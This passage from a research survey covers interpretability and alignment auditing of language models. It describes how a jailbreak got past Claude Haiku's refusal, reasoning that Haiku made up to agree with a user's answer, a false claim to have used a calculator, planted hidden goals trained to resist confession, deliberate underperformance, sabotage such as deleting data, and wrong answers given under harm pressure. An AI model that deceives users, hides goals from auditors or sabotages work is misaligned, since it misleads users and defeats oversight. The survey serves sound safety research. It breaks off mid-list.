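The late warning in the second row probably appeared because the team did not suppress the features on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply. The result in the last row was less predictable. It can be explained by a group of "warning" features in the graph, which the assistant and refusal features normally inhibit. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training pushed Haiku so strongly towards a standard apology that the apology displaces a warning, which might have been more useful to the person asking.

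To see whether this pattern was general, the team averaged the influence of features on one another across many prompts and drew graphs for 200 varied harmful requests. Features for particular dangers, such as blackmail or assassination, feed into general "harmful request" features, which feed into several dozen refusal features in a few loose groups. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The team hypothesizes that a model learns about separate kinds of harm while learning to predict text, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a common refusal. It did not track the model during training to see those connections form.

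### A jailbreak that lasts until the end of the sentence

The team also studied a prompt that hid a dangerous subject in a simple code and asked for instructions. Haiku decoded the word, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence.

The graphs suggest several failures in a row. Haiku put the hidden word together in pieces, with separate features pushing for separate letters. The pieces were combined only in the output, so until Haiku had written the word, there was no feature for the dangerous subject that could have triggered a refusal. After that, features for the subject and for giving instructions were active, but features for a request to make the dangerous thing became active only once Haiku had restated the request in its own words. Even then, it had only about a 5 per cent chance of refusing, because each next word depended heavily on grammar and on what Haiku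 had already written.

To test the missing connection, the team switched on a feature for making the dangerous thing right after the decoded word, and Haiku refused immediately. Features for the subject in general never made a refusal the most likely outcome, however strongly the team raised them. This supports the idea that Haiku had both pieces of information but failed to combine them.

The graphs were less helpful in explaining why Haiku refused only once it began a new sentence. "New sentence" features seemed to help cause the refusal, so suppressing them should have weakened it. With attention frozen, Haiku instead refused more directly. When the team let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The important step seems to run through attention, which the graphs leave out. Because the graphs contain only active features, they also cannot show why refusal features were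 inactive earlier. Other jailbreaks may work differently.

### Arithmetic that starts from the user's answer

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the team found cases where that text did not describe how the model reached its answer. In one case, the team asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot compute that cosine on its own, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 was 4, and that the user was right.

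The graph for the digit 8 started from the user's 4 and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by. These activated a feature for 4 divided by 5, which showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would produce it. When the team replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, Haiku again wrote 0.8, but the graph ran through features for 64 and for taking square roots.

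Changing the user's claim confirmed the difference:

| Answer the user claimed | Cosine that Haiku wrote | Haiku's final answer | Haiku's answer to the square-root question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. When the user claimed 3, Haiku therefore got the cosine question right, but its working included an invented step that someone marking only the final answer would have missed.

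The team also suppressed each group of features in the graph. In all five tests, the most likely first digit changed from 8, which Haiku had originally given a probability of 67 per cent. Without a hint from the user, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and wrote −0.8939. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method does not capture everything and could have missed one.

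A harmless version of the same mismatch appeared in addition. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it did this, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The cosine case is promising but not decisive evidence for Anthropic's bet on interpretability. Researchers had already exposed unfaithful reasoning by varying hints, as in the table, which requires no access to the model's internals. The graph adds an account of how the model produced one particular reply, which could help when nobody has thought to vary the right part of the prompt. But the team started with a clear guess about what it would find, and it says harder audits would not start with one. The team also could not explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

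### A goal tied to the assistant

The most direct safety test used a version of Haiku with a planted goal. Sam Marks and others at Anthropic trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. They first trained Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of such flaws. According to these documents, reward models favour things like chocolate in recipes and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then rewarded Haiku for exploiting only some of the flaws, and penalised it for mentioning them. Haiku began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

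Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder on this model, using ordinary text and the invented documents but no conversations. One feature represented the flaws in reward models. In ordinary text it fired almost only on passages about the invented study. But when the team formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with the assistant, it fired on all 100, whatever they were about. Without that format it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Training seems to have tied the planted idea to the assistant character.

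To check that this mattered for behaviour, the team suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Probability before | Probability with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

By contrast, Haiku's habit of adding chocolate to recipes, which the researchers had rewarded directly, came mostly from strong links between recipes and chocolate that did not involve the reward-model features. A model can therefore have a habit that fits its hidden goal without depending much on that goal in the moment. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed Haiku's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

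Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for features that are active whenever a model acts as the assistant, without first guessing its goal. Their test was easier than a real audit because they knew the goal and the transcoder had learned from documents that spelled it out. A goal that a model developed on its own might have no such feature. Marks and colleagues separately tested whether auditors who had not been told the goal could find it.

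### Beyond single prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and admit that they are "undoubtedly a biased sample". One well-tested case is enough to show that a commercial model can use a step it never writes down or work backwards from a hint. It does not show how often hallucinations come from misfiring "known answer" features, or how often written reasoning is false.

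The low success rate matters even more when the method finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous hidden mechanism, and the method would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the method never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80), or about 16 per cent. The quarter comes from the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and nobody has measured a real detection rate. The team wrote that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update".

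It is also hard to tell how much the graphs added to simpler methods. The researchers say many mechanisms surprised them, but they did not write down their predictions in advance or run a blind comparison. Speed is a better argument for the graphs. A practised reader can usually get the overall picture of a good graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. However, the prompts were only tens of words long, and Anthropic noted that the reasoning of newer models runs to thousands.

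In November 2025, Purvi Goel and others at Anthropic went beyond single prompts by writing 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when each question followed a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Haiku was giving wrong answers instead of refusing. The team called this effect harm pressure and said its results were preliminary.

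Testing the model from outside would have been enough to find the fall in accuracy, but its cause was less obvious. On 93 per cent of the questions, the "correct answer" feature from the team's earlier work on attention was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, which suggests that Haiku had not usually lost track of the right answer. The attention heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, which rules out the explanation that they had selected the right one and a later step had reversed the choice.

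The cause seems to be how the heads compute their attention scores. A "refuse and redirect" feature normally fires when the assistant sees harm in a request and offers something else. In the relevant heads, it combines with features for harmful phrases to lower attention. For one pair of these features, the effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. The lower attention blurs the difference between the two options, and the wrong one often comes out slightly ahead. Suppressing only the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

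This looks more like interference than a plan to mislead the user. With two options, 48.1 per cent is close to chance, while a model that reliably tried to mislead would choose the wrong option nearly every time. The team did not settle the question. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything is being withheld, which could be worse than an open refusal.

If Haiku attends less to the right option because it treats that option as harmful, suppressing the harm feature there should help, but it did not do so consistently. Raising the harm feature on the wrong option brought accuracy back to 81 per cent. The team thinks Haiku's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. It also saw effects from the part of the activations that its dictionary does not capture. The base model, before its training as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly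 even under harm pressure. The later training must have brought out the behaviour, but the team does not know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

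## The 2027 goal and the objections to it, 2025

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic published its work on attribution graphs, Amodei wrote that the field seemed "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such systems would be central to the economy and national security and act with great autonomy, so he considered it basically unacceptable for people to have no idea how they work.

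Amodei also saw uses for interpretability beyond detecting hidden goals. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it, but seeing inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Interpretability could let lenders use AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires them to explain their decisions. It could also help settle whether deceptive AI is a real danger. Models had lied in experiments that steered their training somewhat artificially, but nobody had caught one developing a general intent to deceive people to gain power. Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun", if one ever appeared.

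### A goal and a bet

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Over the longer term, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). This would be a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, as well as the model's general strengths and weaknesses.

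The 2027 goal is a target, and Amodei attaches no probability to it. He forecasts the MRI, so he would be wrong if it failed to appear by 2035. He does not explain how the goal and the forecast are related. They probably differ in scope, since the MRI has to work on "even very advanced AI" and map a model's abilities as well as its faults.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* reports that "AI companies" project a timeline of 5 to 10 years, but it cites only Amodei and leaves out the 2027 goal.

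The distinction matters because, on Amodei's own dates, the MRI could come too late, and only the 2027 goal would deliver something in time for the systems he was worried about. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027 and the MRI in 2030 at the earliest, the gap is at least three years. Amodei doubted that companies would slow down by themselves, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He proposed export controls on chips to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. That would not fill a three-year gap, although 2027 was the early end of his estimate for powerful AI.

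### The evidence, and scans before release

Amodei cited three kinds of progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, had traced circuits such as the one from Dallas to Austin, and had run an exercise in which teams, some using interpretability tools, looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

He acknowledged that this fell far short. Even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would be about 3 per cent. The real share was lower, because most of those features never fired in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

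He nevertheless expected scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He gave the example of models at AI Safety Level 4, a high tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Developers would use a scan as a doctor does, to diagnose a problem, treat it with further training, and scan again. He did not want governments to require this yet, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' memo takes up that idea but argues that disclosure would probably not be enough to rank companies' efforts, and suggests that a federal agency develop standard measures.

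### What the goal's words could mean

Amodei did not define the terms of the 2027 goal, and each of them allows a modest and a demanding reading.

| Words | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| "interpretability can … detect" | It helps people who also use other methods | It finds what other methods miss |
| "reliably" | It works more often than not, on models like those already studied | It works nearly every time, on new models and in unfamiliar situations, with few false alarms |
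| "most" | Over half of the kinds of problem people already know about | Over half of everything wrong with a model, including problems nobody has thought of |
| "model problems" | Any fault, such as flattery or an invented fact | Chiefly hidden goals, deception and power-seeking |
| "by 2027" | Before the end of 2027 | Before 2027 begins |

Researchers could test the weak reading by training different flaws into several models and giving the models to investigators who do not know what the flaws are. The tools pass if they help find more than half of the flaws. A few models are enough if the results are good, because tools that caught only half of such flaws would find five out of five about 3 per cent of the time.

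The strong reading of the goal requires a harder test. The models would have to be as capable as the newest ones on sale and have goals they have learned to conceal. A second group of investigators would work without access to the models' internals, to show what the tools add. The test would also include some models with no hidden goal, to measure false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the tools miss fewer than one goal in a hundred, the investigators would have to find about 300 hidden goals in a row. False alarms would also be a problem in everyday use. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real case.

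Another test uses serious problems discovered after a model's release, so none need to be planted. Anyone with the records can check whether the scan before release flagged each problem, and over time the scans should have caught more than half. This is the only one of these tests that covers problems nobody thought of beforehand, though it misses any that never surface.

### Nanda's case for a portfolio

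Neel Nanda once accepted the common argument that detecting deception requires looking inside a model, because a deceptive model can fake its answers far more easily than its computation. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) called this argument "an isolated demand for rigor" because it holds testing a model from the outside to a standard that interpretability does not meet either.

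His main reason is that it is hard to prove a model is not deceptive. Even an auditor who understood 99 per cent of a model could not rule out deception in the rest. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but is not sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that researchers' tools cannot read.

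He is more hopeful that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned than that it can show the opposite. The 2027 goal covers only the first, easier task, while a release decision depends on how strongly a clean scan indicates that a model is safe. A scan that detects 60 per cent of hidden dangers would satisfy "most". But if an auditor thought a model had a 20 per cent chance of hiding a danger, a clean result from that scan would lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent, even if the scan never raised a false alarm, and few people would release a very powerful model at that level of risk.

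Nanda proposes treating interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Probes take so little compute that they could run on every conversation and trigger a more demanding check, such as having another AI read the model's reasoning. Steering might make a model believe that nobody is testing it, which would make ordinary tests more informative. Interpretability tools could also suggest explanations of strange behaviour for researchers to verify by other means.

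A weak method can still help if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose outside tests miss a hidden problem 20 per cent of the time and an internal method misses it 75 per cent of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both fail in 15 per cent of cases. If the internal method catches only problems that the tests would also have caught, both fail in 20 per cent of cases.

Nanda first wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction, because on closer reading Amodei had not explicitly claimed this, but he stood by the rest. The two still disagree about the future. Amodei sees a "realistic path" to reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI, while Nanda sees none without a breakthrough. Nanda admits that such forecasts are shaky, above all because AI systems may soon do much of the research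 themselves. His standard is also far stricter than the goal's. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by an AI much smarter than people. His argument therefore counts against the strong reading of the goal but hardly at all against the weak one.

In the discussion below *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Nanda thought this would plausibly help if anyone could do it, but he doubted that the understood part would be as clean as it looked. For example, a dictionary's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact strengths of its features. Another commenter added that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts they address.

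The other reply supports Amodei. Asking a model about its hidden goals has worked well in experiments, but those models had little training in what to say about themselves. Companies heavily train their products to sound friendly, so a product's internals may be a better guide to its goals than what it says. Nanda agreed in principle and said he had tried to list methods that don't look inside the model and could still work after such training.

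### Segerie's critique of the theories of impact

Some of these objections are older than the goal. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, criticised Nanda's list of 20 "theories of impact", meaning accounts of how interpretability research would reduce risk.

Segerie argued that using interpretability to audit a model for deception was "out of reach", partly because there may be nothing to find. He quoted Evan Hubinger, who compared a deceptive model to a cleaning robot in a factory. The robot has no plan for a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, though it might still seize power if the chance came. Scanning the model while it handles ordinary prompts would then find no such plan.

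He also argued against trying to make a model safe by checking all its features. The danger of a single feature is badly defined, he argued, just as one can't judge from a single atom how dangerous something built from atoms will be. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model is good at recognising them. Templeton and colleagues conceded much the same about deception features a year later. He thought that even fully understanding a model would not be enough, since people know exactly how nuclear weapons work and still face the risk of nuclear war. He preferred prevention, for instance by steering the industry towards models that reason in readable English.

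Segerie later reviewed his own post claim by claim. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes for detecting models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong and instead claimed that auditing deception *without* interpretability is currently much simpler. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. This objection applies to the strong reading of "detect", and answering it requires comparing mechanistic techniques with ordinary methods.

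Richard Ngo replied to the original post that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his team's interpretability work as a bet on creating new tools for other safety methods. For example, if two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Both replies are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't support a deadline, because people who cannot foresee what research will make possible cannot say when it will do so.

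Dmitry Vaintrob answers the critics more directly in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He accepts that a network could in principle hide a deception nobody could ever decode, but argues that trained networks are a special class of programs, and that what is impossible for programs in general is often possible for the ones people use. He also thinks it may not be necessary to understand every neuron. Engineers can judge a bridge without studying the vibrations in its steel, and deception may likewise be understood at a higher level, where only a few behaviours are active at each token. He presents this as plausible but does not claim it is likely. He mostly agrees with the critics about timing, and thinks human-level AI of some strange kind will very likely arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception from the inside.

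### The argument from complexity

In May 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized the mechanistic approach itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect the equivalent to work for a neural network. They argue that a large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which is often where the risks are.

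The argument about size is strong against attempts to summarise a whole model, but an auditor usually has a narrower question, and the Dallas circuit is a short explanation of one answer. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Segerie's post, wrote that a thorough explanation of a model with a trillion parameters might be a thousand times shorter than the model and still run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People would have to query it like a reference work. He thought the field was very far from this. By his rough estimate, even the work on curve detectors had captured less than a tenth of what training had put into those neurons.

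The objection about rare cases is harder to answer. The 2027 target covers only "most model problems," so it could be met without detecting a dangerous goal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. In one case, researchers needed months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that handled a single task, and the explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list of examples is uneven. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision but do not explain a mechanism, and omits the attribution graphs published two months earlier. In the newsletter edition, they also overstate their opening example by writing that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability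 as a whole. The website edition correctly mentions only sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down instead, with representation engineering, which finds a direction for a property such as honesty and uses it to steer the model. The outside tests of 2025 give this some support, because simple directions of this kind detected concepts better than dictionary features did. They add that a real MRI shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might look more like their method than Anthropic's. The wording of the 2027 goal would allow Anthropic to meet it with representation engineering.

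In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford University responded to similar doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a draft for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them, and that biologists have not been discouraged by the harder task. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people designed the training process and not the mechanisms it produced. His argument from the field's track record is more convincing. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model.

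Potts had no success story to offer on safety, however. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the change from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the company found and fixed the causes without analysing the model's circuits. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts said, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

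## Audits of models with planted problems, 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how many hidden problems a commercial model has, so if auditors find three in a new version of Claude, they may have found all of them or one in ten. Researchers can measure the share that auditors find by planting known problems in a model without telling the auditors what they are. They can then compare the detection rates of auditors with different tools.

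### The contest of March 2025

In the exercise that Amodei cited in April 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted in a model the goal of pleasing reward models, a goal that Lindsey and colleagues also examined with attribution graphs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the planted model on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same invented documents, which describe 52 flaws, and again trained the model to exploit only some of them. In a third stage, they questioned the model about its aims in many ways and trained it not to reveal the goal.

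According to the invented documents, reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so a model trying to score highly also has a reason to hide that goal.

Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three of them found the hidden objective. This shows that people can find a goal of this kind, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. If each team had only a 40 per cent chance, at least three of the four would still succeed about 18 per cent of the time. All four also studied the same model, so the contest tested only one hidden goal.

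Some of the evidence was available without looking inside the model. The model's training to conceal its flaws applied mainly to the assistant's replies, and Marks and colleagues got around it by having the model write other kinds of text. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the flaws. When it continued a passage describing the assistant in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. These rates are low, but generating more samples takes little compute. A hundred samples of the first kind would include at least one revealing text about 70 per cent of the time, and a hundred of the second kind almost always would.

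On the Llama version, both tricks failed almost completely after the third stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that fired where the model exploited a flaw, for example when it added a film recommendation or an unnecessary decimal place. The same feature fired on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviors to the documents.

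This is encouraging for interpretability, because the feature appeared where the outside methods had failed. The dictionary was not trained on the invented documents, whereas the one used in the 2025 interpretability audit was. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama the feature fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have overlooked it. The team did not run a contest on the new model and was unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone.

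### Agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Software agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Anthropic presented three of them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*:

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Explores a model freely, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | Found the contest's hidden goal in 13% of attempts |
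| Evaluation builder | Writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | Holds hundreds of probing conversations at once | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator tended to stick with its first guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose from 13 to 42 per cent. Repetition alone can produce much of this gain, since four independent attempts at 13 per cent include at least one success 43 per cent of the time, but someone still has to identify the right answer.

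In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the contest. Searching the training data is unusually effective here because the planted goal comes from documents that state it explicitly.

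Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so the rates may be lower for other models. The red-teamer's 7 out of 10 also depended on a person reading many suspicious transcripts. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the agents missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, such as holding back on research tasks.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found that agents with a tool that describes activations in plain words beat the baselines on an automated audit of a model with a planted problem (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

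### AuditBench

A single planted goal is a poor basis for comparing tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models with planted behaviours, again built from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellows programme, chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

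The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour and with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only examples of evasive answers, and the harsher one, called KTO, also marked confessions as bad examples. The combinations gave four versions of each behaviour. Before the training against confession, models trained on the documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. The harsher method cut both rates to 2 per cent or less.

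The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of them matched. With 13 set-ups and 16 attempts on each model, there were more than 11,000 audits.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
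|---|---|
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion and prefilling are black-box techniques, which work without access to the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. These techniques helped only when a second model produced many varied inputs at once. On its own, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

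There were five white-box tools, which read or change activations. They were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's output) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Text completion with a helper |
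|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | Harsher | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point apart | Modest gain |
| Transcripts | Harsher | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

Text completion probably works so well on the models planted with documents because they learned the behaviour from plain text and can reproduce it when completing text. Models that learned from example transcripts have no such text to repeat. On transcript models with the harsher training, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

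Dictionary features helped in some cases. One planted behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features, several of which concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion with a helper. On the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. With a helper, the agent got the model to write user messages, and the users in them often claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to succeed in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

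Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

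The comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. The agent received a fixed list of features from 50 generic prompts and could not run the dictionary on its own prompts, while the helper model could write up to 100 new inputs at a time based on the agent's hints. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic's researchers is unlikely to show up on generic prompts. The researchers acknowledge that more work on the tools would probably improve the results. Even so, the best outside methods found more, which counts against the claim that looking inside a model finds what outside testing misses.

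### Tests with innocent models

Neither AuditBench nor the 2025 contest measured false alarms, because neither included models without planted problems. AuditBench also does not penalise the agent for up to nine wrong guesses.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and included models without hidden abilities for comparison. Most of the team was from the UK government's AI Security Institute. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It gave others harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

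Here, probing the models' internals worked better than reading transcripts. Simple deception probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test worked best. It restored every underperforming model to its full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so it was better for restoring ability than for detecting underperformance.

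In an easier test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide. Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who also reviews the results of Anthropic's pre-release audits, then reviewed these results without knowing which model was which and classified all five correctly within two hours.

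Petri's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three models with planted problems. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including a passage in which one model reasoned about its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". Averaging the scores hid this evidence, because even the versions without planted problems behaved oddly in many conversations. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. This is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotages openly, but one that recognised the test and behaved well would be much harder to catch.

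### How planted problems differ from natural ones

Training a model on one narrow subject seems to leave traces that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 models trained this way with those of the models they came from, using text unrelated to the planted subject. From the differences alone, an agent could identify what most of the training had been about, and it did much better than agents limited to chat. The researchers concluded that such traces are artificially strong, since a company trains its products on many kinds of data at once. If so, AuditBench was easier for white-box tools than a real audit would be, yet they still did worse than the other tools.

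*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability methods find in a model with a planted problem depends strongly on how researchers trained the model, as the two halves of AuditBench had already suggested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking planted models for realism, including whether their activations look natural. *Would this change your answer* (2026) uses planted models to compare interpretability tools, but calls it unclear whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

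A planted problem may sometimes be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen, a smaller open model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so an auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may be partly right. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama.

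Planted problems also differ from natural ones because researchers taught these models to keep a secret, whereas a model with a natural problem might decide on its own to keep one. Taylor and colleagues note that this difference could make audits of planted problems misleading in either direction. A model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch because it gives itself away in its written reasoning, or harder to catch because it adapts to whatever the auditors try.

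Auditors have so far found more than half of the planted problems only when the model did not hide its behaviour, when it had learned about the behaviour from documents, or when people read through the suspicious transcripts. When models had learned a behaviour from examples and then had the harsher training against confession, fewer than a quarter of the audits succeeded, even with ten guesses each. That falls short of "most" on even the weak reading of Amodei's goal. A goal that a model acquires by accident probably resembles these harder cases more closely, because the model would not have been trained on 40,000 documents written about that goal.

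## Methods that put activations into words, 2025 and 2026

With a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph, someone still has to work out what each feature means and which features matter. *AuditBench* showed that an agent can fail at that step even when it has a useful feature available. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators published three methods that turn an activation directly into words. All three describe what an activation contains at one point in the computation, but don't explain how the model arrived there.

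### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, typically started from a copy of the model they wanted to study. Using an oracle takes three steps:

1. Run the model under study on a text and save its activations at one or more tokens.
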